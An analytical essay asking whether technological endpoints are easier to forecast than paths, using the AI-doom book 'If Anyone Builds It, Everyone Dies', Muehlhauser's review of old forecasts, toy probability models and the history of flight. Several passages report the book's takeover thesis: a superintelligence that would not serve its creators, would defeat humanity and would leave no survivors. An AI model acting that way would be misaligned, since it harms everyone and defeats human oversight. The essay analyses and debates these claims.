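# Are endpoints of technological change easier to forecast than the paths toward them?

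## What the claim says and how history can test it

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will be able to build, when they will build it, and how it will affect the world. Most forecasts combine an endpoint with a path toward it. An engineer in 1890 might have predicted that people would one day fly, and also that they would do it by 1950, with steam engines, in France. Some forecasters hold that the endpoint is easier to predict, and that one can often know where a technology will end up while having little idea of the dates, designs and intermediate steps that lead there.

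The best-known recent statement of this view is part of an argument about artificial intelligence. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks. They argue that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die, but they say they don't know when this would happen. They therefore need to explain how people who cannot predict AI news two years ahead could still be confident about the eventual outcome. Their explanation is a general claim about forecasting, so the history of other technologies is relevant to it.

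### Easy calls and hard calls

In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares sort questions about the future into "easy calls" and "hard calls". They consider it fairly easy to notice that the laws of physics seem to permit something and to predict that someone will eventually do it. Predicting exactly when has been much harder, on their reading of history. They also count as easy the question of what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence soon. They decline to guess how long AI will take to gain all the advantages a machine could have over a brain: "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints."

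The book's introduction, which Lincoln Quirk quotes at length in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, illustrates the idea with two everyday examples. You will almost certainly not win tomorrow's lottery, though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can work out where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

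The book also contains a story about an AI taking over, and *One Extinction Scenario*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains why the story isn't offered as a prediction. Each choice in such a story can look plausible alone, but a few of them together are enough to make the whole sequence very unlikely. (Ten steps that each have an 80 percent chance, given the steps before, all come true about 11 percent of the time.) The page adds that the outcome can still be likely when "many paths lead to the same destination". If the paths lead to different outcomes, uncertainty about the path makes the endpoint uncertain too.

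Yudkowsky had a version of the idea long before the book. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot guess a single turn, yet he is confident that the car will get there, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. Similarly, he cannot predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves but can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster. He writes that "not knowing the actions, we can justifiably know the consequence". In the supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* repeats the point with the chess program Stockfish.

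He says this confidence requires that the friend want him to catch the flight, plan well enough, and know the city. A reader replied under the post that this isn't mysterious, because a thermostat set to 20°C lets anyone predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The driver and the thermostat both detect deviations and correct them. Nobody steers technology as a whole. Competition may correct for failures in a similar way, so that when one team of inventors fails another succeeds, but the airport story doesn't show this. The idea that outcomes don't depend on particular people is an old one about history in general. H. G. Wells, in *The Discovery of the Future*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in 1902, argued that science could throw light on the future as well as the past. According to The Spectator (1902), he sided with those who thought the world would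 be much the same if Napoleon had never been born.

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, gives the version of the claim closest to ordinary technology. He summarizes Yudkowsky's position as saying that the journey is a lot harder to predict than the destination. In his example, physics makes it easier to predict that people will one day send a probe to the Moon than to predict the year they will do it, or what rockets will be able to do five years from now.

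Matthew Barnett objected in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the claim reverses the usual pattern in forecasting without good reason. Forecasts normally get worse as the horizon (the time between a forecast and the date it refers to) grows. For example, the weather in ten days is harder to predict than the weather in three. Barnett also thinks the claim serves to shield arguments about AI risk from testing.

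### What Muehlhauser found in old forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, tracked down many old technology predictions and read histories of invention for *Futurism's Track Record* (2014). His impression was that educated mainstream opinion almost always underestimates, by a wide margin, what will become technically possible. People who regularly made forecasts did far better on that question, as long as their predictions didn't grossly violate known physics. They were often too optimistic about timing, and they showed little ability to predict a technology's long-term social effects or which working prototypes would make commercial sense or become popular.

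He calls this an impression. He wanted a systematic survey but didn't have one. One of his readers warned that without a rule for choosing old forecasts, one ends up studying the people who were right or spectacularly wrong. Luu's *Futurist predictions* later attempted something like the survey he wanted.

Another weakness is in a footnote, where Muehlhauser uses the drift of expert opinion to judge technologies that nobody has yet shown to be possible or impossible. He writes that hardly any intellectual elites in 1955, outside a small group that included Alan Turing and John von Neumann, thought a machine with general, human-like intelligence was feasible, and that many more did by 1980. This may be a sensible way to form a belief, but as a way of scoring forecasts it counts them as successes before the predicted technology exists, and people disagree about whether human-like AI will exist.

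Still, if his impression is roughly right, it only half supports Yudkowsky and Soares. The futurists he describes were bad at predicting timing, which is part of the path, so that failure fits the claim. But they were also bad at predicting whether a product would become popular and what it would do to society, which are both part of the endpoint.

### Three sorts of endpoint

An *endpoint* is the state that a forecaster expects a technology to reach eventually, whether or not the forecast gives a date. The *path* is everything on the way there, including the dates, the order of events, the designs, the actors and the intermediate levels of performance. A *milestone* is one checkable event or measurement on the path, such as a first flight or the price of a solar panel in a given year.

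Forecasts of endpoints differ a lot in how much they assert. A *feasibility claim* is only that people can build the technology. An *adoption claim* is that many people will use it, or that it will displace its rivals. A *consequence claim* is about what it will do to society.

Airships show that people can be right about what a technology will be able to do and wrong about its adoption and consequences. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post dates the idea to the late seventeenth century, the first prototype to the middle of the nineteenth, and mass production to the years just before the First World War. Anyone who had said that a lighter-than-air ship could carry people under power was right. Many writers in those centuries also predicted how airships would change the world, and the commenter says nearly all of them were wrong. Airships could not capture cities or sink navies, and as civilian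 transport they were dangerous and expensive. He attributes the failure to details that were hard to foresee, such as the strength of the frame and the drag of the wind. If he is right, the claims about adoption and consequences failed because they depended on details of design, which are part of the path.

The book's claims divide in the same way. Quirk listed the claims it describes with the phrase "easy call". Some are close to feasibility claims, for instance that artificial minds will exceed human minds, or that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. Others are consequence claims, such as that a superintelligence will not dutifully serve the people who created it, and will remake the Earth in a way that leaves no survivors. Quirk accepts the feasibility claims and is less persuaded of the rest. Barnett draws the line in nearly the same place. He does not dispute that superintelligence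 is physically possible or could be dangerous, but he rejects the step from there to doom being more than 80 percent likely this century without a global pause. Quirk would stop the development of superintelligence and Barnett would not, which makes it a little more telling that they draw such similar lines. A good historical record for feasibility claims would support the claims that neither man disputes, but it would give much less support to the ones they do.

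"Eventually someone will go do it" is a slightly stronger claim than feasibility, because a feasible technology can stay unbuilt if nobody cares to pay for it. In practice, a working example shows both that the technology is feasible and that someone was willing to pay for it. When there is no working example, it is unclear which condition wasn't met.

### Why "someday" is easier to satisfy than a date

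The supplement's example of a hard call is the timing of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had been the first to predict nuclear chain reactions, wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, he could not have told it that the first weapon would be ready to test in six years.

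True enough. But look at what each forecast needed in order to succeed. "Someone can build such a weapon" would have come true if the first test had taken place in 1945, 1955 or 1985. "In six years" could come true in only one of them. Take an imaginary forecaster in 1939 who gives the bomb a 90 percent chance of arriving within thirty years and spreads that chance evenly over the years. This person is 90 percent sure of the endpoint and 3 percent sure of any given date, and the gap comes entirely from the wording. For any forecaster at all, however ignorant of physics,

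P(it ever happens) ≥ P(it happens by 1950) ≥ P(it happens in 1945),

because each of these events includes the next. A finding that undated endpoints come true more often than dated milestones would therefore tell us almost nothing about technology. An undated forecast also has no day on which it fails. Its author can always ask for more time.

Breadth also makes a forecast safer, even when no date is involved. "You will not win the lottery" is a safe forecast mainly because it covers nearly every outcome. A commenter on the 2008 post raised this objection to someone else's example, the claim that nature "optimises" for entropy. The commenter argued that being 99.9999 percent sure of landing in a class that contains 99.9999 percent of all states amounts to knowing nothing. Yudkowsky's chess example avoids this problem because "Kasparov wins" excludes a vast set of possible final positions,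 and believing it means assigning the remaining class more probability than ignorance would justify. Forecasts of technological endpoints have to be checked the same way, by comparing their confidence with the share of possible outcomes they cover.

The remedy is to compare endpoints and milestones only when they are equally specific. Either both should have dates, with windows of similar width, or neither should, and each should rule out about as much as the other. This still leaves plenty to compare, because many statements about the path need no date. One of Barnett's opponents in the 2024 thread cites Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed from the example of birds that people would be able to fly, and notes that early designs had birdlike wings, which later builders dropped. "People will fly" and "they will do it with wings like a bird's" are both undated, and both could have turned out false,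 but only the first, the endpoint, came true. The example is therefore fair evidence for the claim, unlike Szilard's missing date.

Some endpoints are too vague to compare with what happened. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, observes that forecasting seems to work best with clear definitions, and that producing them takes a lot of work. He describes a partial fix from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, which asks several overlapping questions about a fuzzy concept and combines the answers. Researchers can't put new questions to the people who made old forecasts, but they can break a broad statement into the checkable claims it contains and score those, though some of its meaning will be lost.

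### Sorting the cases

A forecast can serve as evidence only if its author wrote it down before the event and meant it as a forecast. The second requirement excludes most fiction. Muehlhauser's readers brought up a 1946 Murray Leinster story with networked home computers and something like a search engine. Another reader replied that the pulp magazines printed so many varied stories that one could find a match for almost any later invention.

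Ideally, the same person should have forecast both the endpoint and the milestones. Comparing a physicist's endpoint with a journalist's dates would mostly measure differences between the two forecasters. The test must also include endpoint forecasts that failed, along with the famous successes. Yudkowsky and Soares give one example of an easy call that failed, though it comes from outside technology. Anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die in her 1972 plane crash, but she survived.

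Each case then falls into one of four cells.

| | Path right | Path wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Endpoint right** | Doesn't separate the two | Favours the claim |
| **Endpoint wrong** | Counts against the claim | Doesn't separate the two |

A forecaster who got both the endpoint and the path right, or both wrong, doesn't show which was easier to forecast, so the comparison rests on the other two cells. The top right holds the visionary with bad dates. The bottom left holds the forecaster, often forgotten, who correctly predicted the prototype, its date and its first customers but wrongly expected it to spread worldwide. If endpoints and paths were equally hard to forecast, cases would land in these two cells about equally often, like coin tosses, and six out of six would land in the top right by luck one time in 64. (Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.) With historical cases,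 that figure overstates the evidence for the claim, because visionaries with bad dates are the ones whose forecasts survive in collections.

Two scoring decisions could bias the result. The first is how many milestones must come true for a path to count as right. A path contains many milestones and an endpoint is usually one statement, so requiring every milestone would make nearly all paths wrong, for the same reason that a ten-step story is unlikely to be right at every step. It is fairer to count a path as right if most of the milestones the forecaster named came true. The second decision is how to score endpoints that have not arrived. A forecast without a date remains open unless later evidence has ruled it out. A forecast whose date has passed is wrong as stated, even if the technology arrives later. A single forecaster can also need more than one entry. For example, people who predicted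 the airship were right that it could be built but wrong about what it would do.

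## When an end state is more predictable in theory

Barnett complained that forecasts normally get worse as the horizon grows, but there are exceptions. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the example of a traveller who could be almost anywhere an hour after she sets out but will predictably be at her destination after five hours. Whether a technology resembles the traveller depends on why her position becomes easier to predict. There are several possible reasons, and each requires its own assumptions. In a 2024 comment replying to Barnett, one person gave three examples: a chemical reaction, a radioactive atom and a game of chess.

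### Settling into an equilibrium

The stable products of a chemical reaction are often easy to predict, while the unstable compounds that form along the way are hard even to observe. The products are predictable because the mixture ends up in the same state from many different starting points.

Cooling works similarly and has simpler arithmetic. Suppose a cup of tea is left in a room at 20°C, and you know only that it started between 60 and 100 degrees. If the gap between tea and room halves every ten minutes, the tea will be between 40 and 60 degrees after ten minutes and between 21 and 23 after fifty, so an uncertainty of forty degrees has shrunk to less than two. After a few hours the tea will be so close to 20 degrees that you can predict its temperature without knowing how fast the gap halves.

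Barnett accepts the chemical example because, he says, there are strong theoretical and empirical reasons to think that chemicals settle into an equilibrium. He has seen no comparable argument that advanced AI, however people develop it, leads to one particular equilibrium. Even with such an argument, he adds, it would take more evidence to show that everyone dies in that equilibrium.

A chemical system may also fail to reach its most stable state. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but diamonds do not noticeably turn into graphite. So an argument from equilibrium has to show that there is only one equilibrium and that the process will reach it soon enough to matter.

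### An event with no fixed date

A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, however long it has already lasted. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion.

For something closer to a technology forecast, imagine an event with a half-life of 20 years, meaning that the chance that it still hasn't happened halves every 20 years. The probability that it has happened by year *t* is

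p = 1 − 2^(−t/20).

A forecaster who knows this will state p as the forecast. With probability p the event has happened and the squared error is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p it hasn't, and the squared error is p². The average of the two is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is zero for a forecaster who is rightly certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 50 percent.

By year 2 the event has a 7 percent chance of having happened, and the expected error is 0.06. By year 20 the chance is 50 percent and the error is 0.25, the worst possible. By year 100 the chance is 97 percent and the error is only 0.03. So the distant forecast really is the best of the three, and the forecaster needs no knowledge of the date to make it. (The two-year forecast is nearly as good, for the dull reason that the event probably won't have happened yet.)

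Now add a 30 percent chance that the event never happens at all, which multiplies every p by 0.7.

| Year | Chance it has happened, if it must happen eventually | Expected squared error | Chance it has happened, if there is a 30% chance of never | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.06 | 5% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.25 | 35% | 0.23 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.03 | 68% | 0.22 |

The error at year 100 is now about seven times what it was, and barely lower than at year 20. Forecasting for an even later year hardly helps, because the error levels off at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Once the chance of "never" goes above about 6 percent, the forecast for year 2 is more accurate than the forecast for any later year.

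A forecaster who says "I can't tell you the date, but it will happen" needs a reason to believe it will happen. In the atom's case, nuclear physics provides that reason. With such a reason, not knowing the date doesn't weaken the forecast of the endpoint.

The commenter who brought up the atom also applied the idea to the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. On his rough figures, the currents will collapse before 2095, with 2050 as the median date. They would then have a more than 95 percent chance of being gone in 2100, but only about a 60 percent chance of still running in 2040. The arithmetic is fine, but the calculation assumes that the currents will collapse and treats only the date as uncertain. Anyone who gives them a 30 percent chance of surviving indefinitely falls in the right-hand half of the table.

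### A much stronger player

In the chess example, a spectator can predict the winner but none of the moves. This depends on the winner's skill, which has no counterpart in the tea and atom examples. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky notes that the best he can do when guessing Kasparov's next move is to look for a good move himself, and he would guess the same move for a weaker grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't affect his predictions about moves, only the probability he gives to the final position being a win for Kasparov.

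Everyone knows the rules of chess, and the moves fully determine the result. But the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that nobody, Stockfish included, can work out everything that follows from the rules. A stronger player's move that surprises you is evidence that the position has consequences you hadn't seen.

One reader of the 2008 post objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom, although nobody can calculate its bounces. Another reader argued that chess is different. Someone who knew the odds of each bounce could work out from those odds alone that the ball will reach the bottom, but a weaker player with odds for each of Kasparov's moves would also need to know that Kasparov is *trying* to win in order to predict the winner.

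Barnett thinks the analogy leaves out too much to be an argument about AI. Chess has two players, and he asks why the future should pit all of humanity against all AIs, with each side acting as one player. AIs might instead compete with each other, or work for people who do. Chess is also zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and he asks why building an advanced AI would put people in a game like that. The AI might not want to win, either because it isn't an agent or because it wants some other outcome. He also asks what "win" would mean. An AI could win by ending up with more resources than humanity or by killing everyone, and these outcomes are very different for people. He thinks that once someone fills in these details, the argument looks much weaker than the rule that Stockfish beats humans.

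Yudkowsky and Soares already concede part of this in the supplement, where they predict only that smarter AIs will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This claim is reasonable but conditional. If a superintelligence has a goal that rules out human survival, and is strong enough to achieve it from its starting position, then not knowing its exact moves is no reason for comfort. The second condition is needed because skill can't make up for every disadvantage. Even a brilliant chess player can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares have other arguments for both conditions, but the chess example assumes them.

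### Physical limits

Physics can make an endpoint easier to forecast by ruling out alternatives. In 1920 the German physicist Albert Betz published a proof that an ideal wind turbine can capture at most about 59 percent of the energy in the wind blowing through the area its blades sweep. Anyone could have used his result to forecast a limit on the efficiency of ordinary turbines a century ahead, without knowing who would build them or what they would look like. They could not have used it to predict how many turbines people would put up.

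More often, a forecaster observes that physics doesn't forbid something and concludes that people will eventually do it. This conclusion requires an extra assumption, which Bostrom states openly as the Technological Completion Conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that neglecting a line of research only delays the result, because people may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

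He also describes how the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Even if the conjecture is true, development might stop. Each of these possibilities is a reason to give "never" in the table a probability above zero.

Bostrom's argument supports claims about what is feasible, but he claims much less about what people do with their capabilities. Having a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. The results may depend on laws, cultures, individual choices, chance and the order in which technologies arrive, and he describes these as often hard to predict. His argument also depends on someone being able to tell what is feasible before anyone has built it. For this he recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical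 applied science", which uses established physical laws and computer simulation to study systems that nobody can yet build. He grants that it won't always give a clear yes or no.

### Climate and weather

Another reply to Barnett was that people can make reasonable predictions of the climate in 2100 even though they can't predict the weather two months ahead. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, explains why in *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007). In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered that very slight differences in starting conditions can lead to very different weather. Such a difference might change the day a storm arrives or the track it takes, but the region's average temperature and rainfall over the period would stay about the same. Similarly, nobody can predict when a particular man will die, but the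 average age of death for men in industrialised countries was about 75.

Barnett answered that this compares averages with single values, and averaging reduces error at any horizon. A single coin toss gives either 0 or 100 percent heads, while the share of heads in a hundred tosses will usually be within ten percentage points of half, whether you toss them today or in 2100. To see how the horizon affects predictability, you have to compare the same quantity at different dates, such as the climate in 2040 and in 2100. He says the nearer one is easier to predict, as with the weather. Someone else in the discussion added that people who project the climate of 2100 almost always have projections for 2040 and 2070 too, much as an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit can say where it will be next month.

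Climate scientists have made roughly the comparison Barnett asks for. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, took ten-year average temperatures from 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for future emissions. They split the uncertainty into natural fluctuations, disagreement between the models, and differences between the scenarios. The natural fluctuations stay about the same size throughout the century, while the other two parts grow. Measured in degrees, then, the far future is less certain, and Barnett is right.

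However, Hawkins and Sutton also divided the uncertainty by the amount of warming expected since 2000, and for the global forecast this relative uncertainty is lowest about 40 years ahead. Over the first decade or so, the expected warming is small, and natural fluctuations can hide or even reverse it. After about four decades the warming stands out clearly, but the emissions scenarios are starting to diverge, and the relative uncertainty rises again. For the British Isles, where natural fluctuations are larger, it is lowest at about 65 years. The dip is shallower if one measures warming from the 1971–2000 average, which Hawkins and Sutton think is more relevant to planners. Their method is fairly simple, and Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, note that such splits have historically relied on assumptions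 about how the mean and variability respond to outside influences.

I find nothing in this that settles the matter for technology.

The role of emissions scenarios in climate forecasting does carry over to technology. People's choices make long-range climate forecasts uncertain, so climate scientists make conditional projections, one for each path that emissions might take. A forecaster who says unconditionally that a technology will take over the world has to predict people's choices too.

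### Random walks

In a random walk, every period adds a new, independent shock, and nothing pulls the quantity back. If a typical shock has size σ, the typical forecast error after *n* periods is σ√n. With one shock a year, the typical error is therefore ten times as large for a hundred-year forecast as for a one-year forecast. Forecasts of technology costs are more like this than like the cooling tea, in that their measured errors grow with the horizon.

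An equilibrium helps a forecaster less if shocks keep coming. Suppose a quantity loses half its distance from its normal level each year and also receives a fresh shock with standard deviation σ. The variance of the forecast error is σ² after one year and σ²(1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 4/3 σ² in the long run. The typical error therefore rises from σ to about 1.15σ and levels off. This is far better than a random walk, but the distant forecast is still slightly worse than the near one. The tea became easier to predict because the only uncertainty was about its starting point.

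### Competing technologies

Some random walks are certain to end, though nobody can predict where. The economist W. Brian Arthur used this to explain why the winner among competing technologies can be unpredictable. He set out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

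Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer keeps their old machine until it wears out, then picks whichever new technology is worth more to them at that moment and sticks with it. A technology's worth to a buyer depends on the buyer's own taste and on how many people have already adopted it. An observer knows all of this except the order in which the old machines will wear out, so to the observer, the next buyer is equally likely to be of either type.

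Under *constant returns*, buyers follow their own taste, regardless of how many people have already adopted each technology. A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each buyer, in a random walk like a running count of coin tosses, so it gets harder to predict as more people buy. But A's *share* of the market gets easier to predict, because the lead grows only with the square root of the number of buyers. After 100 buyers the share is typically within about 5 percentage points of half, and after 10,000 within about half a point.

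Under *diminishing returns*, a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it. Hydroelectric power is an example, because the best dam sites are used first. If A gets far enough ahead, even buyers who prefer A choose B, so the lead can't grow past a certain size and the market again ends up evenly split.

Under *increasing returns*, a technology becomes more attractive the more it is used, either because its makers learn from experience or because users benefit from having the same thing as their neighbours. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives railway gauges as an example of the second. When two such technologies, A and B, compete, either can shut out the other. If A gets far enough ahead, even buyers who prefer B start choosing A. From then on everyone buys A, so its advantage keeps growing and B never recovers.

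Suppose, for illustration, that B's natural customers switch once A is 50 buyers ahead, and that A's natural customers switch once B is 100 ahead. The standard formula for a random walk between two barriers gives A a 100/150 chance of winning, or two in three, and lock-in takes 5,000 buyers on average. The observer can confidently forecast that the market will be split fairly evenly after the first 100 buyers, and that one technology will eventually take the whole market. But his forecast of which one has an expected squared error of 0.22, and a longer horizon does not reduce it, so the early split is easier to forecast than the eventual winner.

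Economists call this *path dependence*, meaning that the final state of a process depends on early, often accidental events. Arthur illustrates it with an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver cares which side of the road to use. Everyone will eventually drive on the same side, but which side might depend on a dog running into the road. An endpoint can therefore be predictable when described generally ("everyone will keep to one side") but not when described specifically ("everyone will keep left"). Similarly, someone in the 1890s could have correctly predicted that motor vehicles would replace horses without knowing whether they would run on steam, electricity or petrol. Path dependence most affects adoption claims that name the winning technology.

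In this deliberately simple model, buyers can't wait to see which technology wins, and sellers can't cut prices to get ahead. If the improvements from experience eventually run out, both technologies may survive. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to show diminishing returns eventually and to share the market fairly predictably, though other economists have applied his ideas to the choice between nuclear reactor designs. He also said no one had yet shown whether his results held in any part of the real economy.

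### Drawing balls from an urn

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a simpler model of the same ideas. Hand's *History Matters* teaches it with a spreadsheet.

1. Start with one red and one blue ball in an urn.
2. Draw a ball at random, then put it back along with another ball of the same colour.
3. Repeat. If the first ball was blue, the urn now holds two blue and one red, so the next draw is blue with probability 2/3.
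4. In general, if *k* of the first *r* draws were blue, the next is blue with probability (k + 1)/(r + 2).

After two draws, the chance of two blues is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. The chance of two reds is also ⅓, which leaves ⅓ for one of each. Likewise, after any number of draws, every possible count of blue balls is equally likely. In each run the share of blue settles to a stable value, but that value differs from run to run, and before the first draw a final share of 5 percent blue is as likely as one of 50 percent. Even if the urn begins with two blue balls and one red, blue ends up in the minority one time in four.

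The forecaster can predict the final share much better after watching some draws. If 70 of the first 100 draws were blue, the final share of blue will probably be within about 9 percentage points of 70 percent. The endpoint has become fairly predictable only because the forecaster has seen the early part of the path.

In Pólya's urn, the chance of drawing blue equals blue's share of the balls. Hand also describes a version in which the chance rises more steeply than the share around the halfway mark, so a colour with a small lead is drawn more often than its share. An even split is then unstable, and the urn soon locks in to nearly all red or nearly all blue, as Arthur's market does under increasing returns. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews the general model, in which the chance of adding a black ball can be any function of the current fraction of black balls. If the chance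 falls as the fraction rises, the urn approaches a single predictable mix, whatever happens in the early draws. If the function is steep enough in the middle, there are two possible endpoints, and even a forecaster who knows the function exactly can't tell which one a particular urn will reach.

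## Flight: the aeroplane, the supersonic airliner and the personal aircraft

Birds made it clear that something heavier than air could fly, but it was much less clear whether a person could. For centuries, most people who tried used flapping wings. Sir George Cayley turned flight into a problem of calculation 94 years before the first powered aeroplane flew.

### Cayley's calculation

Cayley, in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), thought it ridiculous to tie wings to a man's arms. He reckoned that over two-thirds of a bird's muscular strength is in its breast, while the muscles a man could flap with make up perhaps a tenth of his body. But he had noticed that large birds, once they are moving fast, often fly level with their wings still. The wings then only hold the bird up and don't propel it, so a builder could use a fixed surface for lift and an engine for thrust.

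He worked through an example. A man and his machine weigh 200 pounds together and hang from a cloth sail of 200 square feet. The sail tilts at six degrees to its path and moves at 35 feet per second, or about 24 miles an hour. At that speed, by his estimate, the air presses on the sail with a force of about 200 pounds, at right angles to the cloth. Nearly all of this force points upwards. The part that points backwards is 200 × tan 6°, or 21 pounds, so a steady pull of 21 pounds keeps the machine in the air. That takes 21 × 35 = 735 foot-pounds per second, about 1.3 horsepower. (The drag of the pilot and frame would add to this, as Cayley said.)

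The missing part was what he called a "first mover", an engine with more power for its weight than an animal's muscles. He estimated that a light one-horsepower steam engine would weigh about 163 pounds with coal and water for an hour. In his example one horsepower holds up only about 150 pounds, so this engine could not have lifted itself. A bigger sail at a flatter angle would need less pull but would weigh more. He also mentioned an engine that burned oil of tar and need not weigh more than 50 pounds per horsepower. Its backers had given it up because it cost about eight times as much to run as a steam engine. Eighty years later the lightest steam engines still weighed about 60 pounds per horsepower. The Wright brothers' 1903 petrol engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.

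Cayley also took measurements from birds. A rook weighs about a pound for each square foot of wing and can skim at 34.5 feet per second, so his imaginary machine is roughly a rook scaled up to carry a man. In a March 1810 sequel, he added that migrating birds fly many hundreds of miles without stopping, which suggested that flying takes little effort.

He was "perfectly confident" that families would soon travel by air with their belongings, more safely than by water, at 20 to 100 miles an hour. People now travel that way, but "soon" was badly wrong. Some of his confidence came from news that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had risen into the air on flapping wings. The published reports left out the balloon that carried most of Degen's weight.

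### Newcomb's squares and cubes

The best-known argument that people would not fly is an article by Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer. Today in Science History dates it to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight and shortly after a piloted machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley had failed at launch. The article reappeared, with some additions, in Newcomb's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

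Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. Newcomb was willing to believe that a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case might fly round a room carrying a button. At twice the size it could carry two or three buttons, and at some larger size it could not lift itself. He doubted that a machine below that size could carry a man. He noted that insects fly easily, while people say that a condor full of food can barely get off the ground.

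The geometry is correct, but lift depends on speed as well as area:

lift ∝ area × speed².

If the machine doubles in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much, but it can carry that weight by flying √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. As long as drag stays the same fraction of weight, the power it needs per pound rises by the same factor. Larger machines therefore need better engines, and the limit on size depends on how good engines get, which Newcomb didn't calculate.

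Earlier in the same essay, he acknowledged that a tilted plane can carry any weight if it moves fast enough. But he imagined a plane ten feet square travelling at several hundred feet per second, and asked how its pilot could stop without crashing. The Wrights' machine had five times the wing area and flew at about 45 feet per second. Its first flight was into a strong wind, so it passed over the ground at roughly jogging pace.

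The argument also assumes that the larger machine is an exact copy of the smaller one. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that builders could change the design as they made larger machines, and Newcomb agreed that his law applied only to machines of the same model. Two years earlier, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb had wished for a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tons, slightly over his limit, but it isn't stiff enough. The Wrights got stiffness by bracing two cloth-covered wings together with struts and wires.

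In the same 1901 article, he predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. In 1896, Langley had already flown a steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile over the Potomac.

Newcomb had a better answer to the argument from birds. He wrote that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly", since a machine has to carry about 150 pounds of pilot that a bird doesn't (the passage is reproduced in William Beaty's 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Newcomb's paper*). The objection is fair, because the heaviest flying birds weigh less than 50 pounds. Birds proved that flight was feasible only up to about their own weight, and showing that something heavier could fly required a calculation like Cayley's.

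Newcomb called his case against long-distance flight as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact. He allowed for exceptions, such as a substance a hundred times as strong as steel or a way of reversing gravity. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew in stages from St. Louis to New York without either, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's sentence against him.

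### Wilbur Wright and H. G. Wells in 1901

Wilbur Wright was also wrong about the date. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908, he admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew in 1903, and he said the shock had stopped him making predictions. In the summer of 1901, the brothers had tested a new glider at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, which produced much less lift than they expected from the published tables. They went home and made their own measurements in a wind tunnel.

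As far as is known, nobody wrote the remark down at the time, and it makes a good story for a prize-giving, so it is weaker evidence than a written forecast. Wilbur did put his belief in the endpoint in writing, telling the engineer Octave Chanute in May 1900 that he had been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". He knew as much about gliding as almost anyone alive, yet he missed the date by 48 years. He was too pessimistic, unlike Cayley and most of the futurists Muehlhauser read about.

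H. G. Wells, who later forecast atomic energy, predicted in *Anticipations* (first published in 1901) that a successful aeroplane would fly and return safely long before 2000, "and very probably before 1950" (Wells, 1902). The Wrights flew in 1903, and by October 1905 they had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. Wells's forecast came true more than forty years before 1950, but a window that wide shows little skill at timing.

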